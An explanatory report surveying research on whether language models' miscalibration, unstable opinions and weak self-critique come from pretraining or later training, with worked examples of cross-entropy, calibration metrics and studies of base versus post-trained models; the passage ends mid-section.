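# Whether language model deficits in self-knowledge, consistency and self-critique stem from pretraining

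## What is being asked, and how are language models trained?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating what comes next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, the model learns to predict a very large body of existing text. Post-training covers everything after that and turns the model into an assistant, a coding agent or a math problem solver. Researchers disagree about whether pretraining or post-training causes models to misjudge their own answers, give unstable opinions or overlook faults in arguments.

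It is easy to get a confident wrong answer from a language model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with public weights, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave 3 July, then 15 June, then 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

A model's stated opinion can depend on how the question is worded. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models judged whether using a tool was a wise choice, then answered a reversed version of the question in which "no" favoured the tool. Four models, three of them from the Qwen3.5 family, mostly answered "no" to both versions. Seven others kept the same leaning under every reversed wording.

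Models can give circular proofs on harder material. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level mathematics in which experts graded model proofs, OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored zero for its attempt to prove an identity in combinatorics. Its several paragraphs seemed to go in circles, and the grader wrote that the model "eventually just assumes what is to be proved".

### Next-token prediction

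Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six fully open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens for all but the smallest model. At each position, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far.

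Pretraining scores those probabilities with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. For example, if each word in "Cats chase mice" is one token, a model might give "Cats" a probability of 0.1 as the first token, "chase" 0.5 after "Cats", and "mice" 0.25 after "Cats chase". With natural logarithms, the three losses are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.39, for a total of 4.38, or 1.46 per token. If the model had given "mice" a probability of only 0.01, the loss for that token would have been 4.61. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss.

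Only the token in the text matters to this calculation. If the text had read "Cats chase cars", training would have raised the probability of "cars", so training favours true statements only to the extent that the text is true. The loss does, however, favour probabilities that match real frequencies, which matters considerably for calibration.

### What the later stages reward

The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. It will often answer a question if an answer is the likely continuation, but it has not been trained to be an assistant.

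Mid-training uses the same loss on a different mix of text. K2-Horizon's mid-training used about 1.9 trillion tokens, with more long documents, worked reasoning, code and instruction following, plus records of agents carrying out tasks. Developers draw the boundaries of this stage differently. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training.

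Post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning, which applies next-token training to example answers. This trains the model to imitate the examples, so if the example answers are all confident, the model is trained to answer confidently whether or not it has learned the relevant facts.

Preference training rewards answers that people like better, so it rewards accuracy only to the extent that raters notice it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the reward model and trains the language model to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

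Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own attempts at a problem. A program checks the final answer, or runs the code against tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at one question. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO's training signal weakens when the attempts all agree. Checking only the final answer does not reward sound steps, and a model can often reach the right answer through flawed ones. On olympiad problems with a definite answer, *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) found that the early reasoning model DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer 63% of the time, but none of those solutions was fully correct. The method also requires answers that can be checked,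 and *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) described it as largely confined to formal settings. A program cannot check an opinion unless somebody first decides which opinion to reward.

Real pipelines mix these methods. For the largest K2-Horizon model, developers trained five copies by reinforcement learning in separate domains, one of which included declining to answer. They then merged the copies and ran a final round of supervised fine-tuning. "Post-training" therefore covers a combination of methods, and two post-trained models may have been trained quite differently.

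### Measuring the failures

A language model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.30 | 3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9² = 1.65 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.20 | 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6² = 1.40 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap weighted by each group's share of the answers, here 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25. The Brier score, which doesn't use groups, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with a right answer scored as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Here it is (1.65 + 1.40) / 10 = 0.305.

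Zero is perfect for both ECE and the Brier score, but the two measures can rank models in opposite orders. This model got five of its ten answers right. If it had given every answer 50% confidence, its ECE would have been zero and its Brier score 0.25, but a user would have learned nothing about which answers to trust. If it had given 90% to each right answer and 10% to each wrong one, its ECE would have been worse, at 0.10, but its Brier score would have been much better, at 0.01. ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped, a choice that researchers rarely justify, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026).

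Both measures need a confidence figure. Researchers can use the probability that the model assigns to its answer, or they can ask for verbalised confidence, a figure the model gives in its reply. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that either can be well calibrated while the other is not. Verbalised confidence also raises the issue of introspection, which is whether such a report draws on the model's internal state or only on text about models.

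Accuracy cannot stand in for measures of self-knowledge, consistency or self-critique. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models fill gaps in formal proofs and rate their confidence. GPT-5.2 succeeded 61% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.12. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 62% of the time but had an ECE of 0.27. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 41% of the time, with an ECE of 0.13.

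Opinion consistency means giving the same view when the wording, format, order or occasion changes but the question does not. Often no correct answer exists, so neither accuracy nor calibration applies, and a model can be perfectly consistent in a one-sided view. Format can have a large effect. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that turning a neutral A-or-B question into a yes/no question in English raised answers equivalent to B by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. Summary scores are especially sensitive to such changes. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 moved 2.1 points on the economic axis of the Political Compass, a popular ideology quiz, when the language changed. The shift almost disappeared with a paraphrased questionnaire, even though answers to individual items on the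 original and paraphrased questionnaires correlated at 0.79 or more for every model and language.

Self-critique is finding faults in one's own output, and self-correction is repairing them. A model that is good at judging arguments in general may still miss faults in its own. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often write proofs containing steps that they reject when shown those steps in isolation. *QED* (2026), which describes a system that writes proofs for open problems, reports that a model checking its own proof tended to accept its own errors, even in a separate session.

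Circular reasoning uses the conclusion, or a restatement of it, as a premise. Mahdavi and colleagues illustrate it with a "proof" that the square root of 2 is irrational. The proof starts from the assumption that the number is irrational. Since irrational numbers are not fractions, the number is not a fraction, and the proof concludes that it is therefore irrational. Because every step follows, a checker looking for false statements or invalid steps can miss the fault. Circular reasoning also needs its own test because it is uncommon. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) sorted failed proofs by type of error and found that four other types, such as vague arguments and hidden assumptions, made up most of them, so an overall error rate is a poor measure of circularity. In the gap-filling test of Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 64 of the 154 proofs by Mistral's Magistral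 returned to an earlier step. This repetition is a different fault from circular reasoning, because a derivation can return to an earlier step and still be valid.

### What "stems from pretraining" can mean

The claim has at least four readings, and evidence for one of them may count against another.

The next-token objective might cause these deficits. Kalai and colleagues argue that it causes factual errors, and that a base model would generate some falsehoods even if its training text contained no errors. If so, cleaner text would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

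The failure might instead come from the training text. People write with too much confidence, contradict themselves and beg the question, and a model that predicts their writing well will reproduce some of that. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the field, traces models' cognitive biases partly to the text they learn from. If that is right, training on different text with the same objective should give a different result.

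Pretraining might also cause a deficit by leaving something out. Finished prose seldom shows its author looking for mistakes in a draft, so a model may get little practice at finding them. The deficit would then stem from pretraining only in a weak sense, since later training could supply the skill.

The claim is hardest to test if it means that pretraining fixes a disposition which later training only brings out. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) distinguishes a latent bias, which a model acquires in pretraining, from the observed bias in its answers. One such bias is a preference for a treatment with a 90% survival rate over one with a 10% mortality rate. Pretraining could be the origin of this bias even if the base model showed almost none of it, so finding no bias in a base model does not refute this version of the claim.

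The rival answer is that later training introduces the failure. It could harm calibration because most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so training towards high scores rewards guessing. The origin of decision biases is less clear. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) documented them in instruction-tuned models but left open whether they came from pretraining, grew during fine-tuning, or both. Song and colleagues think both stages contribute, as does the models' architecture. In most language models, each token can draw only on earlier ones, which makes the models sensitive to order whatever the text contains. Because this design is the same at every stage, comparing stages cannot isolate its effect.

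### Four kinds of test

The easiest test is to compare a base model with its post-trained version. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave both versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B a questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The base model scored within the human range on three of the four scales, and the post-trained version scored lower on those three. This suggests that later training caused the difference, but the result comes from one pair of models, and Meta's post-training combined several methods, any of which could be responsible. The result is also consistent with a disposition already latent in the base model. In addition, a base model may fail a questionnaire because it does not keep to the answer format.

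Base models can also be trained on the kind of data normally used in post-training. The pretraining data for K2-Horizon include instruction-following examples in the style of supervised fine-tuning, and mid-training adds agent records in chat format. A fault in such a model might come from these data rather than from ordinary pretraining text.

Checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, can help narrow down when a failure arose. The K2-Horizon release includes 380 checkpoints from six models, covering every stage of training. If overconfidence jumps between two neighbouring checkpoints, the cause lies in the training between them. But several things tend to change together. During the first part of mid-training, the text became more specialised, the passages became four times as long, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, fell to a tenth of its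 peak. A jump in overconfidence during that period would therefore have at least three possible explanations.

Researchers can separate some causes experimentally by swapping fine-tuning data between models. They take two base models whose post-trained versions fail in different ways, train each on the other's fine-tuning data, and check whether the pattern of failures follows the base model or the data. Itzhak and colleagues, who introduced the method, found that cognitive biases mainly followed the base model. But their controlled experiment used only two base models, which differed in architecture as well as pretraining text, so the result cannot be attributed specifically to the text. The experiment also tested only supervised fine-tuning, using a technique that needs less compute because it trains a small set of added weights, and some bias scores changed substantially when only the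 random seed changed.

Targeted training tries to remove or create a failure directly. Liu and colleagues created opinions in three base models using survey questions on which two demographic groups disagree. They varied the share of training answers that came from one group from 0% to 100%. When the models answered without reasoning first, they leaned further towards the better-represented group than the training data did, at least on questions whose meaning the training had covered. On other questions the lean was weaker. This shows that later training can create opinions, but not where the opinions of commercial models came from. When training is meant to remove a failure, a model that improves only on the questions in its training may have learned answers rather than a general skill. A quick and broad improvement could mean either that the training added a skill or that it activated one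 that pretraining had left dormant.

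## Why might next-token prediction cause these failures?

Pretraining can teach self-knowledge, consistent opinions or self-critique only where they help a model predict text written by others. There are several arguments that they seldom do. These arguments concern different failures and imply different things about what later training can repair.

### One model, many authors

The training text comes from many people who disagree. A model predicts a passage best by inferring what kind of person is writing and continuing as that person would. The loss does not reward holding one view across all passages. If these premises are right, a base model has no opinions of its own and expresses the opinions of whichever author the context suggests.

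Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tried this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A-type authors believed one set of propositions, B-type authors believed another, and O-type authors believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with the three types equally common, and trained a small language model on them without labelling the authors. Of the articles the model produced, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author and 36% only an O-type author. A simple classifier identified the author's type from the model's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it generated A-type propositions 89% of the time. The model could therefore imitate each type of author, but it had no beliefs about the toy world that stayed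 the same across articles. Andreas sees no reason to expect such beliefs from a model trained on authors whose own beliefs are incompatible.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds apply a similar idea to conversation in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). In a game of twenty questions, a person picks an object and sticks to it, but a model without a hidden scratchpad only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player asks the model to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the model sometimes names a different object that fits just as well. In their view, a base model plays characters in the same way and has no "true authentic voice" of its own.

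There is also evidence from a real base model. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. According to Andreas, GPT-3 truthfully answered roughly 38% of them with an ordinary prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% with one full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained facts about the questions.

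The many-authors argument accounts for answers that vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose that 60% of the authors who might have written a passage favour some policy. A model that in effect draws a new author for each answer will contradict itself in 48% of pairs of answers (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). But if each author is consistent, and a new wording gives no clue about who is writing, the share of answers in favour stays at 60% under every wording. The argument therefore doesn't by itself account for a systematic bias, such as answering "no" both to a question and to its reverse. To explain that, the wording would have to change which author seems likely, or the authors would need to share the bias.

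A mixture of authors also doesn't easily explain contradictions inside a single document, since most individual authors are fairly coherent. Andreas quotes a GPT-3 variant that described never eating grilled cheese before a mother's death, then wrote that the mother had always made it. The essay *Insofar As I Think LLMs "Don't Really Understand Things"* describes a similar fault in proofs, where a model defines a symbol and later uses it in an incompatible way. The essay compares such a model to a bag of unassembled map pieces. One commenter replied that computer science undergraduates and professional mathematicians often make the same mistake, but a mixture of coherent authors would still not produce it. Andreas treats such cases as failures to infer an author's state or to stay consistent with it, and suspects that limits in the training data, context length and architecture cause them.

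In post-training, the model learns to write as a single character, the assistant. If its opinions vary because it learned to imitate many authors in pretraining, post-training should make them steadier, at least on the subjects that the training covers.

### No text describes the model

All of a model's pretraining text was written before the model was finished, so none of it describes what that model can do. If the model has learned only to predict text, its statements about itself must be based on descriptions of other things, such as people, computers in general or earlier AI systems, and would match its real abilities only by chance.

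In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 fifteen problems of kinds it handles poorly, such as counting a list of 29 letters or decoding a simple cipher. It got two right, so they regenerated those replies and got wrong ones. After each wrong answer, they asked how difficult the question had been "for you", from 1 to 10. GPT-4 answered 1 all fifteen times. In one case it explained that counting characters was "a straightforward task for a computer program". Plenty of text would support that claim, which is true of ordinary computer programs but was false of GPT-4.

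The result rests on only fifteen ratings, and because GPT-4 had been through post-training, it does not show what the base model would have answered. It does show that post-training had not supplied the missing information. A cleaner test would vary the character in a base model's prompt. If the argument is right, the abilities claimed in its answers should match the character more closely than they match the model's real accuracy.

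This should be fairly easy to fix, because the model lacks information about itself. Developers could train it on its own record of successes and failures, though they would have to repeat this whenever its abilities changed. The argument applies only to what a model states about itself. It doesn't show whether the model assigns low probability to answers that are likely to be wrong, because doing so doesn't require a description of the model in the training text.

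### Drafts that readers never see

A third argument is that finished prose rarely shows self-critique. False starts, checks and decisions about what to try next mostly stay in the author's head or in discarded drafts. If models learn best what appears in their training text, pretraining should make them better at writing conclusions than at testing them.

Seth Herd, who has published on the brain mechanisms of decision-making, develops this idea in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*. His examples of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, include pausing in a long problem to ask what to consider next and making the best case against a conclusion one favours. Much of the skill is remembering to do these things at the right moment. With practice they become automatic, so people barely notice them and seldom write them down.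 Herd suggests that text provides strong evidence of grammar and meaning, weak evidence of reasoning, and even weaker evidence of how people manage their reasoning.

The argument is plausible but weaker than it may seem. Web text includes forum threads in which people correct each other, reviews that criticize an argument in detail, and the histories of software projects, all of which give a model some practice at finding faults, though mostly in other people's work. Herd's main evidence is a study that compared models' reasoning traces with people thinking aloud. That comparison can help show whether models lag behind people, but not why.

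Herd is also unsure how far reinforcement learning can make up the shortfall, because it may select skills that pretraining has already taught more than it builds new ones. He adds, however, that selecting simple skills in the right order can itself produce a complex one. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) argue that because training typically scores only outputs, a model can imitate a wise person's decisions without any of the self-monitoring that led to them. They suggest rewarding a model only when it gives both a suitable strategy and a good answer.

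One commenter on Herd's essay proposed recording skilled people as they think aloud at work and using the transcripts as training text. This would be a good experiment because, if training on these transcripts with the same next-token loss produced a much better self-critic, it would show that the earlier weakness came from the training text rather than the objective.

The way a model generates text adds to these failures, because its earlier tokens stay in its context and it continues from them even when they are wrong. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the price of a pen that costs $2 less than a pencil, when the two together cost $2.50. When told to answer first and explain afterwards, GPT-4 answered $1.25. Its explanation correctly worked out that the pencil costs $2.25, but then subtracted 2 from 2.25 and got 1.25. When told to explain first, it gave the correct price of $0.25. GPT-4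 could evidently do the arithmetic, but the answer it had already written led it to the wrong result.

Some critics extend this into a general argument against models that write one token at a time. If every token has an independent chance *e* of being a mistake that the model cannot recover from, an output of *T* tokens is fully correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*T*. With *e* at 0.1% and 5,000 tokens, that is about 0.7%. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether errors are independent and unrecoverable in trained systems that work with a verifier. Errors are recoverable when a model can spot and correct them, so the formula is better read as showing how much the accuracy of long outputs depends on self-critique.

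### False text and likely text

If many people write something false, a model that predicts their writing well must give the falsehood a high probability. Lin and colleagues call the resulting false answers imitative falsehoods. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while a smaller version answered that the mirror would shatter.

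This argument implies, unusually, that better pretraining should make the failure worse. Results from 2021 matched that prediction, with the largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The best model overall was truthful on 58% of questions, against 94% for a person with internet access. However, Lin and colleagues had discarded draft questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which put that model in particular at a disadvantage. The argument also implies that training towards a different target should reduce the failure, because the fault lies in the target that the loss sets. Lin and colleagues expected such training to improve truthfulness more than larger models would.

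*Embers of Autoregression* makes a related but broader claim, and it predicts errors that nobody ever wrote. McCoy and colleagues argued that models will do worse whenever the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood. They start from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

In decoding a cipher, the first factor on the right measures how well a candidate message fits the coded text, and the second measures how common such a message is. A perfect decoder would give every wrong message a first factor of zero, so the second factor would not affect its answer. A model decodes imperfectly, so its answer also depends on how common each candidate message is.

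Suppose a model has to decode a sentence that ends "a bridge of their owl". Its decoding favours "owl" over "own" by 20 to 1, but "own" is 100 times as likely in ordinary text. The combined odds are 5 to 1 for "own", so the model gets the word wrong. If better decoding raised those first odds to 2,000 to 1, the combined odds would be 20 to 1 for "owl".

GPT-4 behaved much as this predicts. It decoded 51% of messages in a common cipher when the answer was a probable sentence, but 13% when it was an improbable string of words. It gave correct birthdays for 99% of the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23% of the least mentioned. Its accuracy also depended on how the problem was worded. It multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were written in digits, but 17% when they were written in words with alternating capitals. On another arithmetic task, adding an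 uninformative sentence about returning "an answer based on an input" significantly improved its performance.

These experiments used only post-trained models. The researchers left the effects of instruction tuning for later work, but conjectured that pretraining matters more because it lasts much longer. They claimed only that unlikely answers are harder for models to produce, not impossible.

The follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), gives more evidence about later training because it tested a preview version of OpenAI's o1, which learned by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Older models had been much better at common tasks than at rare variants of them. On the original tests, o1 scored about equally on both. For instance, it scored 100% at forming acronyms from words' first letters and 99.9% from their second letters.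 The gap reappeared on harder versions of two tasks. Accuracy at decoding ciphers also still depended on how likely the message was, ranging from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. This is what one would expect if reasoning improves the fit to the coded text but leaves the preference for likely text in place. But OpenAI did not publish o1's training in detail, and a comparison with older models cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

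*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) offers some evidence that models' errors resemble people's on everyday reasoning questions. Across 42 open-weight models, when a model's margin for an answer was one standard deviation larger, human accuracy was about five percentage points higher. This relationship hardly changed after controlling for how common the wording was. The result is consistent with models copying people's errors, but it would also arise if some questions were harder for any reasoner.

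A model trained on people's text need not inherit their limits. The essay *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of doctors who record what happens to patients with a new disease that they do not understand. To predict that the next words will be "spikes a fever", a model has to learn something about the disease that none of the doctors knew. This is a good reply to the idea that a model cannot exceed the ability of the people who wrote its training text, but it works because the fever appears in the text. If a circular argument is published and nobody objects to it, the flaw does not affect the text that follows, so detecting it does not help a model predict that text.

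### A loss that rewards accurate probabilities

The main argument in pretraining's favour is based on its loss function, cross-entropy. Suppose that after a certain passage, one word follows 70% of the time and another 30%. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. If it gives them 0.95 and 0.05 instead, its average loss is 0.93. Cross-entropy always penalises such a mismatch on average, so a model that minimises it must in some sense track how uncertain it should be. A formal calibration theorem builds on this property. By this argument, base models should be well calibrated, and post-training that rewards something else could make their calibration worse.

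Some evidence suggests that models represent uncertainty internally. Andreas describes experiments with text adventure games in which classifiers reading a model's internal state could distinguish claims the game had not yet settled from claims known to be false. Herd cites classifiers that use a reasoning model's internal state to estimate whether its work is correct, though they transferred imperfectly between topics.

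However, this conclusion covers only part of self-knowledge. The probabilities are for text, so if 70% of writers repeat a superstition, 0.7 is the right probability for it. More importantly, a model's statements of confidence are also text. The loss trains a base model to predict "I'm certain that" as often as people write it in that context, regardless of how likely the model is to be right. The loss can therefore favour both calibrated token probabilities and stated confidence copied from human writers in the same model. This doesn't refute the missing-description argument, but limits it to what models state.

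### Brains also learn by predicting

A different defence is that a system's limits can't be inferred from its training objective. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares language models with people. Evolution optimised people for survival and reproduction, yet somebody doing arithmetic isn't thinking about either. Within a lifetime, according to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and correcting its mistakes, but nobody infers that people merely predict sensations. Alexander concludes that next-token prediction likewise describes what shaped a model, not how it thinks.

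His example from inside a model is how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude tracks its position in the line with helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares quantities by rotating those curves, a method nobody could have guessed from the training objective.

This refutes the claim that a model cannot reason or check its work because it only predicts tokens. The record of AI systems is also evidence against that claim. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) notes that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open mathematical problem in one attempt in May 2026. Training after pretraining may explain much of this success, but the model still wrote its answer one token at a time.

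The analogy does not show that training on this objective and this text taught any particular skill. Alexander concedes this at the end of the essay, writing that differences between people and AI depend on "what specific prediction tasks each entity was trained on". One such difference matters a good deal for self-knowledge. A child who reaches for a cup and misses gets a prediction error about her own reach, but a model in ordinary pretraining never acts, so nothing in its data depends on what it can do. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts does supply such feedback.

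People may not get these skills from prediction either. Herd links the brain's signals for errors and for stopping to think with the same reinforcement learning that teaches movement. Johnson and colleagues suspect that human metacognition is mainly an evolved feature of the brain, though they offer this only as a starting point and allow for culture and development. If either view is right, the comparison with brains gives little reason to expect prediction alone to produce self-monitoring.

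McCoy and colleagues also used evolution as an analogy, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Humans descend from four-legged ancestors and get back pain from walking upright. The two uses of the analogy are compatible, since people can walk well and their ancestry still predicts where they will have pain. Similarly, a model's training objective is a poor guide to what the model can never do, but a better guide to which abilities will need extra training.

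| Argument | Prediction about base models | Prediction about later training |
|---|---|---|
| Many authors | Opinions vary with the apparent author and from one occasion to the next | Training one character makes opinions steadier |
| Missing self-description | Claims about their own abilities follow what text says about people, computers or earlier AI | Accurate data about the model corrects its claims, until its abilities change |
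| Hidden drafts | They seldom check their own work, even on problems they can solve | Records of people thinking help, as do rewards for checking; reinforcement learning helps less if it only selects existing skills |
| Imitative falsehoods | They repeat common misconceptions, more so as they predict the text better | Rewarding truth in place of imitation reduces the errors |
| Pull of likely text | Accuracy falls when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text | Reasoning training narrows the gap but may not close it |
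| Accurate probabilities | Token probabilities are well calibrated, while stated confidence copies the authors' | Rewarding something other than accurate probabilities can harm calibration |
| Alexander's analogy | The objective alone rules out no skill and guarantees none | None about any particular skill |

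## Are models well calibrated when pretraining ends?

Base models are largely well calibrated, if "calibrated" refers to the probabilities they assign to their answers. When a question resembles the training text and the model answers immediately, those probabilities are usually close to its accuracy. They match it less closely when the model reasons before answering or writes out unfamiliar labels. A calibrated model can still state falsehoods, and for some facts calibration makes them unavoidable.

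### Why miscalibration raises the loss

Suppose a model answers a large set of yes/no questions with 70% confidence but gets only 60% of them right. Its average cross-entropy loss is

−(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696

If the model gave the same answers with 60% confidence, the loss would be 0.673, the lowest possible on these questions when every answer gets the same confidence.

Training can correct this overconfidence even though doing so reduces the loss by only 0.023, because training follows the slope of the loss. When confidence is written as log-odds (here the logarithm of 0.7/0.3), the slope equals confidence minus accuracy, or 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. It reaches zero only when the two match, so training keeps lowering the confidence until they do. This works only if the model can distinguish the overconfident group of answers from the rest and adjust them together.

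Calibration also depends on when developers stop training. A model that has memorised its training answers can lower its training loss by becoming almost certain of them, which makes it overconfident on new questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why image classifiers, which are trained with a similar loss, are sometimes badly overconfident. Their developers watch the error rate and often continue training after the loss on unseen images has begun to rise, whereas language model developers watch the loss on unseen text and stop before it rises.

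### Multiple-choice questions

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran an early test on large models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They gave multiple-choice questions to base models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters and measured the probability each model assigned to each answer's letter. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG-Bench, a broad collection of tasks, and even on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few worked examples.

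The multiple-choice format helped calibration, because a model that sees every option and answers with one letter does not have to split its probability between wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Calibration was poorer when the models had to write out the chosen option. It also became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely. The models were evidently better at comparing listed options than at judging whether any of them was right.

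Newer base models are well calibrated on the same kind of test. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports expected calibration errors of 0.02 to 0.07 for seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 base models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of academic knowledge. The smallest Gemma model got only 11.2% of the questions right, close to chance on a test with up to ten options, but its calibration error was 0.07 because its confidence was also low. OpenAI's calibration chart for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, also shows that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, who criticize how the field handles calibration, accept that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks.

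The result does not extend to every task. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) had models name the intent behind a user's request in free text, and used the probability of the whole answer as the confidence score. On this task, calibration error was 0.173 for the Qwen2.5-7B base model, compared with 0.06 on MMLU-Pro, and 0.220 for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 0.04. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.396 on the intent task. The models had no worked examples of the expected labels, and one intent can have several names. The probability of one string may therefore be a poor measure of the model's confidence in the intent, but anyone using it as a confidence score would still be misled.

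### Judging its own answers

Kadavath and colleagues then tested whether base models could evaluate their own answers. They showed each model a question with one of its own answers and asked whether the answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true".

Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually lay near 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers overall. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the question first also helped, though less so on long answers. Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. This could be because a model's own mistakes are, by definition, plausible to it, or because weaker models make more obvious mistakes.

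P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate, made before it answers a question, of the probability that it will answer correctly. The model needed extra training to produce this estimate. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers from the model to each trivia question and calculated the share that were correct. They then added an extra output to the model and fine-tuned it to predict that share. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18%. When the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, P(IK) rose to 78%, although the training had not included any such articles.

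The researchers measured how well P(IK) separated questions the model could answer from those it could not. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question gets a higher P(IK) than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. On new trivia questions, P(IK) scored 0.864. On a task of supplying the last word of a passage, a model trained only on trivia scored 0.606. Its Brier score there was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 50%. Training on four kinds of task, including this one, raised the AUROC to 0.853 and lowered the Brier score to 0.108.

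P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is for any model. To check this, the researchers trained P(IK) on two models of equal size with different pretraining data, then looked at trivia questions that only one of them got right. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only it got right and 0.408 on those that only the other got right. For the second model, the figures were 0.477 and 0.409. These gaps suggest that P(IK) contains some information about the particular model but mostly reflects general difficulty. Base models therefore contain information about their own reliability, but the researchers needed worked examples or fine-tuning to elicit it.

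### From tokens to meanings

A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a longer sentence, so no single token's probability measures its confidence in Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sample 50 answers to each question and group them by meaning. If 35 answers mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin, the model's semantic confidence is 70%, the share of the largest group. The model counts as right if the largest group is right. It is semantically calibrated if its accuracy matches its semantic confidence, for example if it is right on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%.

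Pretraining does not reward this directly, because the loss compares tokens without accounting for which wordings share a meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues explain in three steps why it should happen anyway. They prove the first step, assume the second and prove a weaker version of the third.

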